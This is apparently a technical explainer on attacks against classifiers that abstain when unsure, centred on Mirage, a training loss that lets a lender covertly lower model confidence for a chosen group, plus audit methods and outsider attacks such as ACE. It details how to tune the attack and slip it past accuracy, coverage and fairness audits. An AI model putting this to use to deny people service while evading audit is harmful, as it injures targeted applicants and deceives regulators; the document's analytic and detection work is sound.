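The target gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of (1 − ε)/$C$ and the true class an additional ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner chooses. The true class therefore leads every other class by exactly ε.

For the lender's three classes and ε = 0.15, the true class gets a probability of 0.15 + 0.85/3, or about 0.43, and each of the others gets about 0.28. With 20 classes and the same ε, the true class gets only about 0.19, still well ahead of the others at about 0.04 each. With two classes and ε = 0.10, the true class gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45.

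The two parts of the loss conflict for Applicant A. The model's output of 0.97 for the correct class gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.03, while an output of 0.43 would give 0.84. With ε = 0.15, the Mirage loss is 0.70 for the output of 0.97 and would be zero for 0.43.

Mirage avoids the main weakness of the added neurons because its target depends on each person's true class. A borrower who paid on time has a target of 0.43 for "on time", and one who defaulted has a target of 0.43 for "default". Training toward these targets lowers confidence and favors the right answer, but the loss does not guarantee that the right answer stays first. If the model swapped the probabilities of the true class and another class, giving 0.28 to the right answer and 0.43 to a wrong one, the loss would be only 0.06. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a small penalty is enough to preserve accuracy.

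The target has the same form as label smoothing, a standard technique that usually spreads about a tenth of the probability over all classes to help a model generalise. At ε = 0.15, Mirage spreads 85% of the probability, and only for one group. Label smoothing in a lender's training code would therefore be very weak evidence of manipulation, but the lender would struggle to explain why it smoothed the labels of only one occupation.

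### Choosing ε

The owner needs the lowered confidence to fall below the threshold τ, which requires

$$
\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}<\tau,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{C\tau-1}{C-1}.
$$

At τ = 0.70, the limit is 0.40 for two classes, 0.55 for three and 0.68 for twenty. In practice the owner must stay somewhat below the limit, because the model's outputs scatter around the target.

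At the other extreme, ε = 0 gives every class the same target probability. Nothing in the loss then favours the right answer, so predictions for the target group are close to random guesses. Rabanser and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that they sorted into 20 categories, with pictures of willows as the target group. Accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, close to the 5% expected from random guessing. On their other four datasets, accuracy within the target group also fell close to chance, to 34% with three classes, 9% with twelve, and 51% in both tasks with two.

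An owner that set ε to zero would defeat its own purpose, since it could no longer tell which members of the group were good customers. An ordinary accuracy test could also expose the manipulation. Overall accuracy fell from 57% to 42% on UTKFace, a set of face photographs in which the target group makes up nearly a quarter of the data. It fell from 85% to 78% on Adult, a set of census records in which the target group makes up only 8%. The group's errors explain less than a third of the fall on Adult, so the model must also have become less accurate for other people.

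Rabanser and colleagues found that values of ε between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well. They consider the smallest value that does not cause misclassifications best, because a lower ε separates the target group more clearly from everyone else. A lower ε also makes the attack easier to detect, since the group's confidence falls further below its accuracy.

They also describe variants that they did not test on the five datasets. One adds a weight that balances lowering the model's confidence on the group against classifying everyone else well during training. Another spreads the uncertainty over only the plausible classes. For a borrower who pays on time, the target might be 0.575 for "on time", 0.425 for "late" and 0 for "default".

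A third variant applies to regression, where the model predicts a number and outputs a variance as its uncertainty. Within the target region, the loss penalises any variance other than the one the owner has chosen. In a synthetic test, the true noise in the region had a standard deviation of between 0.2 and 0.35, and the owner's target was 2. The model's reported uncertainty increased sharply in that region and not elsewhere. Unlike the classification loss, this loss does not use the true value inside the region, so nothing in it keeps the prediction accurate.

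### The five experiments

The main results come from one synthetic dataset, two image datasets and two tabular datasets. On each, Rabanser and colleagues compared the ordinary model with the same model after Mirage training. "Aimed-at confidence" in the table is the target probability of the true class, calculated from ε and the number of classes.

| Dataset and task | Target group | Share of data | ε | Aimed-at confidence | Overall accuracy, before → after | Accuracy in the group, before → after |
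|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 3 classes | A rectangle within one class | 5.31% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 97.62% → 97.58% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories of object | Willows, within the category of trees | 1.00% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% |
| UTKFace, age from a photograph, 12 age bands | White men | 22.92% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% |
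| Credit, whether a loan is repaid | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% |
| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.39% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% |

The largest change in any accuracy figure is a rise of 0.17 percentage points for willows, which is less than one picture because the test set contains about 100 willows. The small penalty for getting the order of classes wrong was evidently enough to preserve the right answers.

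Results from larger groups are stronger evidence. The synthetic rectangle contains only about 22 test points, so perfect accuracy there is weak evidence. The Credit group has about 194 borrowers, the Adult group about 820 people and the UTKFace group nearly 1,100. The last two groups are large enough to rule out all but a small loss of accuracy.

The attack also takes away more good service in some experiments than in others. The ordinary model correctly classifies 92% of willows and 94% of the targeted borrowers, so confidence of 0.19 and 0.60 is plainly too low. The Adult group is a weaker example because the ordinary model correctly classifies only 76% of married professionals, compared with about 86% of everyone else, and so had good reason to be less sure of them. Mirage lowers confidence for this group to 0.55, when it should be around 0.76. On UTKFace, the ordinary model puts 38% of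 white men in the wrong age band, so with τ at 0.70, an honest version would probably abstain on many of them too.

The Credit experiment is the closest to the lender scenario, but its data source is unclear. The paper cites the German Credit data of 1994, which contains 1,000 loans and no credit scores. But the experiment tested the model on 9,000 loans and used credit scores to define the target group. The result may well be sound, but anyone repeating it would first have to identify the dataset.

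In the UTKFace experiment, the owner selects the target group by race and sex during training, but the finished network receives only a photograph. It has learned to recognise white men and to lower its confidence when predicting their ages. Similarly, the CIFAR-100 model has learned to lower its confidence for willows, although its 20 categories include trees but not willows. An owner therefore needs examples of the target group during training but does not need to record group membership when the model runs. A lender that never asks applicants about their religion could, in principle, lower the model's confidence for applicants of one religion if other fields in the application revealed their religion.

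Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack on eight other groups, including all women and all Asian people in UTKFace, husbands with more than 13 years of education in Adult, and loans above $20,000 in Credit. They plot confidence and calibration for these groups but give no accuracy figures. All the experiments use neural networks, so the method remains untested on the decision trees that many lenders prefer.

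### How cleanly the attack separates the group

The owner needs the model to predict accurately and the threshold τ to separate the target group from everyone else. If the model's confidence stays above τ for many targeted people, they still get answers. The owner can raise τ to catch them, but the model then abstains on more people outside the group, and its overall coverage falls.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this by the overlap between the target group's distribution of confidence and everyone else's. They do not give a formula, but they presumably mean the area that lies under both curves. This area is 0 if the groups have no confidence levels in common and 1 if their distributions are identical.

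| Dataset | ε = 0 | ε as in the main experiments (0.10 to 0.20) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| UTKFace | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

On this reading, the overlap limits what any single threshold can achieve. The owner has two kinds of failure at a given τ: targeted people who still get an answer, and other people who don't. The two shares always satisfy

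$$
\Pr(s\ge\tau\mid\text{target group})+\Pr(s<\tau\mid\text{everyone else})\;\ge\;\text{overlap}.
$$

This is because every part of the shared area lies either above τ, where it counts toward the area under the target group's curve, or below τ, where it counts toward the area under the other curve. If the curves cross only once, a threshold at the crossing point makes the two sides equal.

For UTKFace at ε = 0.15, the overlap of 0.11 means that the share of white men who get an answer and the share of everyone else who don't must add up to at least 11%. At best, for example, the model could answer 5% of white men while abstaining on 6% of everyone else. That is a workable attack, especially since the model would have abstained on some of the others anyway. At ε = 0.8, the two shares add up to at least 91%, so an owner who wanted to deny answers to 90% of white men would have to deny them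 to at least 81% of everyone else.

A large ε can even defeat the owner's purpose, because training induces doubt only if the target confidence is below what the model's accuracy justifies. With twelve age bands, ε = 0.8 sets a target of 0.82 for white men, although the ordinary model is right about only 62% of them, so the training pushes the model towards overconfidence. The problem is similar on Adult, where ε = 0.5 sets a target of 0.75, almost exactly the group's real accuracy.

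Rabanser and colleagues do not report how often the model abstains, overall or by group, at any threshold. They describe the owner's goal as a model that "overwhelmingly rejects" the target group at a chosen threshold, but they do not say which threshold they used. Rabanser repeats the experiments in his doctoral thesis without adding abstention rates. The evidence consists of the overlap figures and plots of the confidence distributions.

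This gap matters more when there are fewer classes. With 20 classes, the attack aims for a confidence of 0.19, so nearly all the willows would fall below almost any plausible threshold. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.50, so the attack has to keep the whole target group's confidence between 0.50 and τ. It aims for 0.60 in the Credit experiment and 0.55 in Adult, and some people's confidence will be higher than that. The abstention rate at a lender's actual threshold could be anywhere from moderate to nearly complete. Decisions to grant or refuse something usually have two classes, so the missing figures would have been most useful for the two-class experiments.

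The attack can also affect people whom the owner did not choose, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that their attacked models remained slightly underconfident even when they removed the target group from the test data. They suggest that the models had also become less confident about cases just outside the group. If the lender targets applicants under 35, its model might therefore also be less confident about an applicant aged 36.

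### Other ways to cause the abstentions

An owner can also make the model uncertain without a special loss. One way, which Rabanser and colleagues mention, is to corrupt the target group's training data by changing labels or adding noise to the features. If the owner replaced 85% of the group's labels with classes drawn at random, the labels would on average match the Mirage target for ε = 0.15. But a small group has few records, so some kinds of applicant would by chance end up with mostly wrong labels. This fits the paper's warning that such methods are harder to tune and may reduce accuracy.

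The owner can also leave the classifier alone and manipulate the part of the system that decides when to abstain. In a design that Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, a stand-alone filter decides whether each case reaches the classifier. The owner can train this filter independently and add it to an existing classifier. A filter that turns away the target group does not change the classifier's predictions or class probabilities, so a calibration check on the classifier would not detect the bias. Mirage, by contrast, leaves a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its accuracy that an auditor can measure.

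A separate filter is easier to examine, which is a drawback for the owner. Hendrickx and colleagues consider it an advantage that this design makes clear why the system did or did not make a prediction. An auditor with access to the filter could send it pairs of applications that differ only in occupation and compare the results. A filter that measures novelty, rejecting cases that lie far from a stored set of examples, would be harder to judge. If the owner left the target group out of that set, its members would look unfamiliar. The filter's code would not mention the group, so the auditor would have to look for evidence in the choice of examples.

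Rabanser describes two systems that learn to predict and to abstain at the same time. SelectiveNet trains both functions to reach a required coverage, and Deep Gamblers treats abstention as one more class. An owner could presumably change the training of these systems to penalize abstention less for the target group, but this is a guess by analogy. The published experiments manipulate only the highest class probability.

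The simplest method is to change the threshold. Suppose the lender keeps τ at 0.70 for most applicants but raises it to 0.70 + $d$ for the target group. A member of the group then gets no answer if $s(x)<0.70+d$, or equivalently if $s(x)-d<0.70$. Raising the group's threshold by $d$ therefore withholds answers from the same people as subtracting $d$ from each member's confidence.

In the ten-loan example, applicant 1 is the only person from the district who gets an answer at τ = 0.70. A threshold of 0.98 for the district would remove that answer. Overall coverage would fall from 70% to 60%, and the selective risk would rise from 14% to 17%. The lender would get the same result by lowering applicant 1's confidence from 0.97 to 0.65.

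A special threshold is easier to detect than a lowered confidence. The file still shows a confidence of 0.97 next to an abstention, which contradicts any single threshold that the lender has announced. This would be obvious in the log that Sargeant and colleagues recommend, whereas a lowered confidence of 0.65 would look consistent with the abstention. Mirage takes more work than adding a second threshold, but it lets the owner apply one published rule to everybody.

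Moving a single threshold for all applicants is less precise, because it serves the owner only if the target group already ranks low in confidence. Raising the temperature with τ fixed has much the same effect, since it makes every case look less certain and reorders only a few. The owner can still adjust τ slightly without arousing suspicion, because a small deliberate shift in coverage would look like sampling error. Rabanser and Papernot note that an operator who sets the threshold on $m$ validation cases to reach a coverage of $c$ will typically miss by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$. For a coverage of 80% and 1,000 past loans, that is about 1.3 percentage points.

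## Why overall accuracy and coverage do not show it

Suppose a lender's model assesses 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to the target group. The model's predictions are right for 92% of all applicants. With τ at 0.80, it answers 90% of them, and 95% of those answers are right. All three percentages are the same inside and outside the target group. The lender then lowers the model's confidence for the 200 so that the model abstains on all of them, without changing any predicted class. Leaving the predictions unchanged is realistic, since Mirage changed no accuracy figure by more than 0.17 percentage points.

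| Measure | Before | After, τ unchanged | After, τ lowered to restore coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Selective accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Coverage | 90% | 88.2% | 90% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Coverage of the target group | 90% | 0% | 0% |

### What the usual measures count

Accuracy without abstention compares every predicted class with the truth, including those the model withheld. The lender did not change the predicted classes, so the figure stays at 92%. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) recommends this kind of score for evaluators who care about the underlying predictor. But two lenders with identical predictions get the same score, even if they abstain on different applicants.

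Selective accuracy covers only the released predictions. Before the attack, 450 of the 9,000 released predictions are wrong. The attack removes 180 predictions, nine of them wrong, which leaves 441 errors in 8,820, so the error rate is still 5%. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, point out that a classifier scores 100% on this measure if it rejects all its mistakes, however many correct predictions it also rejects.

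Coverage falls by the group's share of the applicants times its former coverage, which here is 2% of 90%, or 1.8 percentage points. A manager might notice the drop from 90% to 88.2% but might attribute it to a change in who applied.

Common practice can remove even this drop in coverage. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe how developers pick a target coverage and then set τ on held-out data to reach it. If the lender lowers τ until 9,000 people get an answer again, coverage returns to 90%, and the model answers 91.8% of people outside the target group. The 180 additional people were just below the old threshold, so about a fifth of their predictions, say 36, are wrong. Selective accuracy falls to 94.7%, but chance alone typically produces a difference of that size between two test sets of 9,000 answers.

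Restoring the coverage works only if the target group is smaller than the share of people the model may reject. White men made up 23% of the UTKFace photographs in the Mirage experiments. A model that abstained on all of them could classify at most 77% of the photographs, and anyone who expected it to classify 90% would notice.

The area under the risk–coverage curve averages the selective risk over all thresholds. In the example, 200 people used to resemble everyone else, and the attack moves them to the end of the ranking. This increases the area by the group's share times the difference between the error rate without abstention and the old area. If the old area was 2%, the increase is 0.02 × (8% − 2%), or about 0.1 percentage points.

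*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) makes a different objection to this area, that it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. The paper proposes dividing the number of wrong answers by all cases, including the rejected ones, before averaging. This measure changed the ranking of competing methods on five of six datasets, so it matters for comparing confidence scores, but it does not help expose a denial of service. At a fixed τ, the risk calculated this way falls from 4.50% to 4.41% when the lender abstains on the target group, because an abstention cannot add a wrong answer.

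Fairness measures usually compare predicted labels. Statistical parity, for instance, looks at the difference between a group's rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, define it for a classifier that gives each person a yes or a no. The formula has no place for an abstention, so the evaluator has to decide how to count one. Suppose the model predicts repayment for 70% of the people in both groups:

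- If the evaluator uses all predictions, released or not, the difference is zero.
- If the evaluator uses only the released ones, the target group has none and drops out of the comparison.
- If the evaluator counts an abstention as a failure to approve, the approval rates are 0% for the target group and 63% for the others.

Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that abstains on predictions that look discriminatory, and they report differences between groups among the people for whom it makes a prediction. This is a sensible way to judge those predictions, but a model can improve its fairness score by abstaining.

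### Uneven abstention without an attacker

Pooled figures hide differences between groups even when nobody manipulates the model. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water. In the chest X-ray dataset, most patients with fluid around the lung already have a tube or other device, and the model can learn to look for the device. Jones and colleagues grouped examples by their combination of answer and cue, and tracked the group on which the model did worst without abstention.

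As they raised the threshold, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The worst groups did less well:

- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On Waterbirds, the X-rays and a set of online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage went from 100% to 50%. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

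Abstention can lower a group's accuracy because it removes the least confident predictions first. If the model is confidently wrong about most of a group, the predictions that remain are mostly errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy is above 50% without abstention and lowers it if it is below 50%, as it was for the worst group in CelebA.

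To check whether abstention treats groups evenly, they compare each classifier with a "group-agnostic reference", which releases the same number of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the earlier example of ten loans with τ at 0.70, the model releases six of its seven correct predictions and one of its three wrong ones, so the reference would release each correct prediction with probability 6/7 and each wrong one with probability 1/3. The district of applicants 1, 8, 9 and 10 has two correct and two wrong predictions, so it would get 2.4 answers on average, but it actually gets one. No one could deploy the reference, since that would require knowing which predictions are right, but it gives a baseline for even-handed abstention at the same overall accuracy. On the worst groups, the real classifiers were substantially less accurate than their references.

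Jones and colleagues chose datasets known for misleading cues, so their results show that the effect can occur but do not measure how often. Training the models to be equally accurate on all groups removed most of the problem, but that requires group labels during training. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) later reported the effect in models that predict a number. On a dataset of medical insurance charges, a higher abstention rate improved predictions for women, who were the majority in the data, but worsened them for men.

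Results for newer models are more mixed. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They set τ so that coverage was about 80% and measured the "coverage gap", the difference between overall coverage and that of the least-answered group. On Waterbirds, the gap was 13 to 22 percentage points when the confidence score was the margin between the two highest class scores. Using the highest class score alone reduced the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the error among the answers by about 2 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs in six kinds of surroundings, the same change reduced the gap by at most 4 points and raised the error by about 4. The worst group fell clearly short of the group-agnostic reference in most of the Waterbirds tests that used the margin, but in none of those on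 NICO++.

Both scores are standard and give the same predicted classes, so an owner could choose between them for their effect on a particular group and give a respectable technical reason. The Waterbirds results also show that large gaps can arise by accident. If the lender in the invented example had denied answers to 30 of the 200 applicants instead of all of them, the gap would look no worse than those Sahoo and colleagues measured in models nobody had tampered with.

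### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, one that places every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If $a$ is the accuracy without abstention and $c$ the coverage, a perfect ranking would give

$$
\text{ideal accuracy}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}
$$

The selective-classification gap is this ideal minus the actual selective accuracy. In the ten-loan example, $a$ is 0.7, so the ideal at 70% coverage is 100%. The actual selective accuracy is 6/7, so the gap is about 14 percentage points.

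Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the outcomes, which no model can predict.
- A model too simple for the pattern in the data.
- Ranking error. The confidence score places some predictions that are likely to be right below others that are likely to be wrong.
- Chance variation, because the developer tests the model on a finite number of cases.
- Practical faults, such as training that stopped short of the best solution, or a population that has changed since.

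They present a theorem that the sum of these terms is at least as large as the gap, but the inequality can fail as printed. If every case has a one-in-ten chance of being a "yes" and a classifier always answers "yes", its gap at 10% coverage is 90 percentage points, yet their formulas for noise, model limits and ranking add up to 10. The terms are still a useful guide to causes. In their experiments, noisier labels, simpler models and a changed population each widened the gap.

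An attack on a target group adds ranking error because it ranks people the model predicts well below people it predicts badly. In the invented example at 90% coverage, the lender replaces 180 answers containing nine errors with 180 answers containing 36 errors. The 27 extra errors, spread over 9,000 answers, widen the gap from 5.0 to 5.3 percentage points. The gap is an average over everyone who gets an answer, so a small group has little effect on it.

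Recalibration cannot undo this, because it hardly changes how applicants rank by confidence. If the lender has pushed the target group's confidence down to 0.60, the group still ranks about level with applicants for whom the model is right only 60% of the time. Separating the two takes information beyond the confidence score, such as the output of a second model that uses the application to predict whether the first model is right. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the ranking error is large when a second model can predict the first model's correctness better than the first model's own confidence does. With the target group's true outcomes, an auditor could train such a model, and it would predict that the first model is right about the group despite its low confidence.

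Rabanser and Papernot assume that the developer wants a small gap. They propose cleaner labels, larger models, averages of several models and bigger validation sets. A lender that profits from the ranking error will not apply these remedies. The five terms also measure only effects on accuracy, so the size of the ranking error does not show whether careless training or a deliberate choice produced it. In an appendix, they do warn that an institution may use uncertainty to justify deferring people it would rather not serve. They recommend reporting each term separately by sensitive attribute and documenting what happens after an abstention.

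### Counting abstentions by group

An evaluator can easily tabulate coverage by group, and in the invented example the table would show 90% next to 0%. This requires only the model's decisions and a record of who belongs to the group, not the true outcomes. Sahoo and colleagues also use a measure that does not depend on τ: the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen outsider. This chance is one half when the group ranks neither higher nor lower than the rest on average, and it is close to zero in the example.

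When a model abstains on every member of a group, the disparity can be detectable even if the group is small. If a model abstains on 10% of people, the chance that it abstains on three particular people for unrelated reasons is one in a thousand. Detection gets harder as abstention becomes more common, so a system that abstains on nearly everyone can easily hide the targeting of a small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many unfavourable outcomes a group must have before the disparity is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If half of all people get an unfavourable outcome, a group of ten needs at least nine. If 90% do, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disparity, even if every member gets an unfavourable outcome.

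The evaluator also has to think of the right group to check. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so tables by race and by gender show no disparity. A model could similarly answer for those two groups and abstain on black women and white men. Kearns and colleagues count $2^d$ possible groups for $d$ protected attributes, which is about a million for twenty attributes.

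Testing a million groups at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false alarms, so the evaluator needs a much stricter threshold. If the model abstains on 10% of people overall, complete denial of service to a group of eight is still significant after correcting for a million tests. Partial denial is harder to detect. If the model abstained on 30% of a group, the group would need roughly a hundred members for an even chance of detection.

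Searching that many groups can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing all subgroups is equivalent to a learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a restricted version of the problem and shows strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups.

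However, the same equivalence suggests a practical method, which is to train an ordinary model to predict the decision from people's attributes and see which attributes it relies on. Kearns and colleagues audited classifiers this way on real data with 18 protected attributes. A similar search on abstentions would probably find a target group with a simple definition, such as the Credit experiment's group of borrowers under 35 with a credit score below 600 and a home improvement loan.

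The search can fail in two ways. Kearns and colleagues multiply each disparity by the group's share of the population, because nobody can reliably measure disparities in very small groups. For the target group in the invented example, this turns a shortfall of 88 percentage points into 1.8, the same as the fall in overall coverage. Ferrara and colleagues cite the criticism that this weighting may leave small groups unprotected. The search also fails if the data lacks the attribute that defines the group. A lender may target people of one religion, or people who once complained, and give the evaluator a file that records neither religion nor complaints.

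If the evaluator does find the group, the lender can answer that the group's members are harder to predict, which is often true. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the usual disparity measures because they cannot separate unjustified bias from the influence of legitimate features. He proposes testing whether group membership still matters among people with the same relevant features. This test would expose a lender that targets a religion, but it would be less effective against one that targets a credit score range and a type of loan, because it would hold constant the features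 that define the group.

### Accuracy on withheld cases

The two explanations differ in how often the withheld predictions are right. If the group really is hard to predict, many of them are wrong. If the lender lowered the confidence of a model that predicts the group well, most of them are right. For a group $g$, the accuracy on withheld cases is

$$
W_g=\frac{\#\{i\in g:\ s(x_i)<\tau \text{ and } \hat y(x_i)=y_i\}}{\#\{i\in g:\ s(x_i)<\tau\}}.
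$$

In the invented example, the model abstains on 20 members of the target group before the attack and would have been right about 13 of them, or 65%, the same rate as for everyone else. After the attack, it abstains on all 200 members and would have been right about 184, or 92%. If the group's data were instead so poor that an unmanipulated model abstained on all 200, its accuracy on them might be 60%. Group coverage is zero in both cases, but accuracy on the withheld cases differs. Pooled across all applicants, that accuracy rises only from 65% to 70% after the attack, so the evaluator still has to know which group to examine.

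If a confidence of 0.70 means that the model is right 70% of the time, and so on for other levels, then predictions below a threshold of 0.80 cannot be right more than 80% of the time on average. If 92% of a group's predictions below the threshold are right, the model's stated confidence is too low for that group. This refutes the claim that the group is too hard to predict, but it doesn't prove that anyone lowered the confidence on purpose, since a model can also be underconfident by accident.

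An evaluator who has only summary figures can calculate the accuracy on withheld cases, because a group's accuracy without abstention is the average of its accuracy on answered and withheld cases, weighted by the share of cases in each. Before the attack, accuracy on withheld cases was (0.92 − 0.90 × 0.95) / 0.10 = 0.65.

Condessa and colleagues proposed a related measure, "rejection quality", to check whether a classifier rejects the right cases. It divides the ratio of wrong to right predictions among the rejected cases by the same ratio among all cases. Before the attack it is 350/650 divided by 800/9,200, or about 6.2. For the 200 targeted applicants it is 16/184 divided by 800/9,200, or exactly 1, which is what rejecting people at random would give. Condessa and colleagues compute it for all cases together, but an evaluator can also compute it for one group.

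All these figures require the true outcome for people on whom the model abstained. In some uses, that outcome exists whatever the model does. For example, the person in a photograph has an age, and a biopsy can show whether a growth was malignant. But if a lender never makes a loan, there is no repayment or default to record. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice among the areas it affects.

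The lender's scheme makes the problem worse because the more applicants give up during the review, the fewer outcomes remain as evidence against the lender. Suppose that 120 of the 200 targeted applicants give up, the reviewers refuse 40, and 40 get a loan. Outcomes exist only for the last 40. If the model had predicted repayment for all of them and 38 repay, its accuracy on these withheld cases is 95%. The lender can object that its reviewers picked the safest applicants, perhaps using something they learned in an interview that is not in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading, so the objection has some force.

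Statistical methods can fill part of the gap, but they rely on assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the available data alone cannot determine a measure that depends on the missing outcomes. One form of "reject inference", used in credit scoring, trains a model on the people who got loans and uses it to estimate outcomes for those who didn't. An auditor who took these estimates from the lender's own model would repeat the deception, because the lowered confidence would look like evidence that the group is unpredictable.

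*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between the people who decide. If loan officers receive files at random and some approve more readily than others, the lenient officers' approvals reveal outcomes for applicants whom stricter officers would have refused. The paper tests this on 10,459 approved home loans after hiding some of their outcomes. The method could help with the 40 applicants whom the reviewers refused, but not with the 120 who gave up before anyone decided.

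Old loans are a more direct source. A lender that served the target group before it began manipulating the model has records of who repaid, and anyone with access to the current model can run it on those applications and calculate $W_g$. This requires no guesswork, but the result describes only the kind of people the lender used to approve. An outsider also has to rely on the lender to supply complete and unaltered records.

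## Attacks on the reject option by outsiders

So far the attacker has been the lender, but outsiders can also make a classifier abstain. They may alter the inputs, slip records into the training data, or sell the lender a model they have already tampered with. Researchers studied attacks by outsiders first. The oldest discussed here date from 2021, four years before Rabanser and colleagues described a model owner who lowers confidence on purpose.

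When an outsider attacks the reject option, the operator is one of the victims. A lender that loses good customers to false "uncertain" labels has a strong reason to look for the cause, and it already has the model, the applications and the repayment records. An outside attacker therefore has to hide the attack from an operator that is much better informed than a regulator.

### Attacks through the inputs

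In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which slightly alters an image to change a classifier's confidence score without changing the predicted class. Attacks on image classifiers at the time usually aimed to make the model predict the wrong class. In ACE, the attacker moves a correctly classified image towards the decision boundary, where the model would switch to another class, and moves a misclassified image away from it. This lowers the model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in its wrong ones. If an alteration would change the predicted class, the attacker makes it smaller.

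In the ten-loan example, the model is wrong about applicants 5, 8 and 10. A complete ACE attack would put those three at the top of the confidence ranking. A lender that answered only the three cases where the model was most confident would get all of them wrong. At 70% coverage, the selective risk would be 3/7, or 43%, up from 14%. Accuracy without abstention would still be 70%.

The main tests used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one series, the attacker could see only the model's predicted labels and worked out the changes on ten substitute networks. For ResNet50, the area under the risk–coverage curve rose from 7.0% to 45.7% while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Ranking the images at random would give an area of about 24%, the network's overall error rate, so the attacked score ranked them much worse than chance. On four other networks the area rose to between 30%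 and 36%, which is also worse than random for each. The effect was probably largest on ResNet50 because all ten substitutes were also ResNet50 models.

An attacker with full access to the model did more damage with smaller changes. If a share $e$ of all predictions is wrong, the worst possible ranking puts every error first, and the area is then

$$
e+e\ln\frac{1}{e}.
$$

For ResNet50, with $e=0.24$, that is about 58%. The attack reached 55.5%, so it had almost completely reversed the ranking.

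Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which learns to abstain and to predict together. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One version answered 77.8% of the images, and the attack raised its error rate on the images it answered from 0.67% to 8.29%. The model misclassified 6.46% of all images, so even if it answered every one of those, its error rate at that coverage could be no higher than 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. The attack therefore made it answer nearly every image it misclassified, and the learned reject option was no safer here than a threshold.

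Averaging several networks helped a little. For an ensemble of five, the area rose from 6.4% to between 29% and 38%, depending on how closely the attacker's substitutes resembled the ensemble. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered images to make it resist them, gave no significant protection.

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that a lender watching its model's accuracy would see nothing wrong. This is true of accuracy over all predictions, but a lender learns the outcomes only of the loans it makes. ACE raises the error rate among confident predictions, so if the lender lends mainly on confident predictions of repayment, defaults would rise and the lender would look for the cause.

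The attacker also needs to know the right answer for every case it alters, and nobody knows in advance whether a borrower will repay. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a second accurate model as a guide. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could instead raise the model's confidence in approvals and lower it in refusals, without knowing which decisions are correct.

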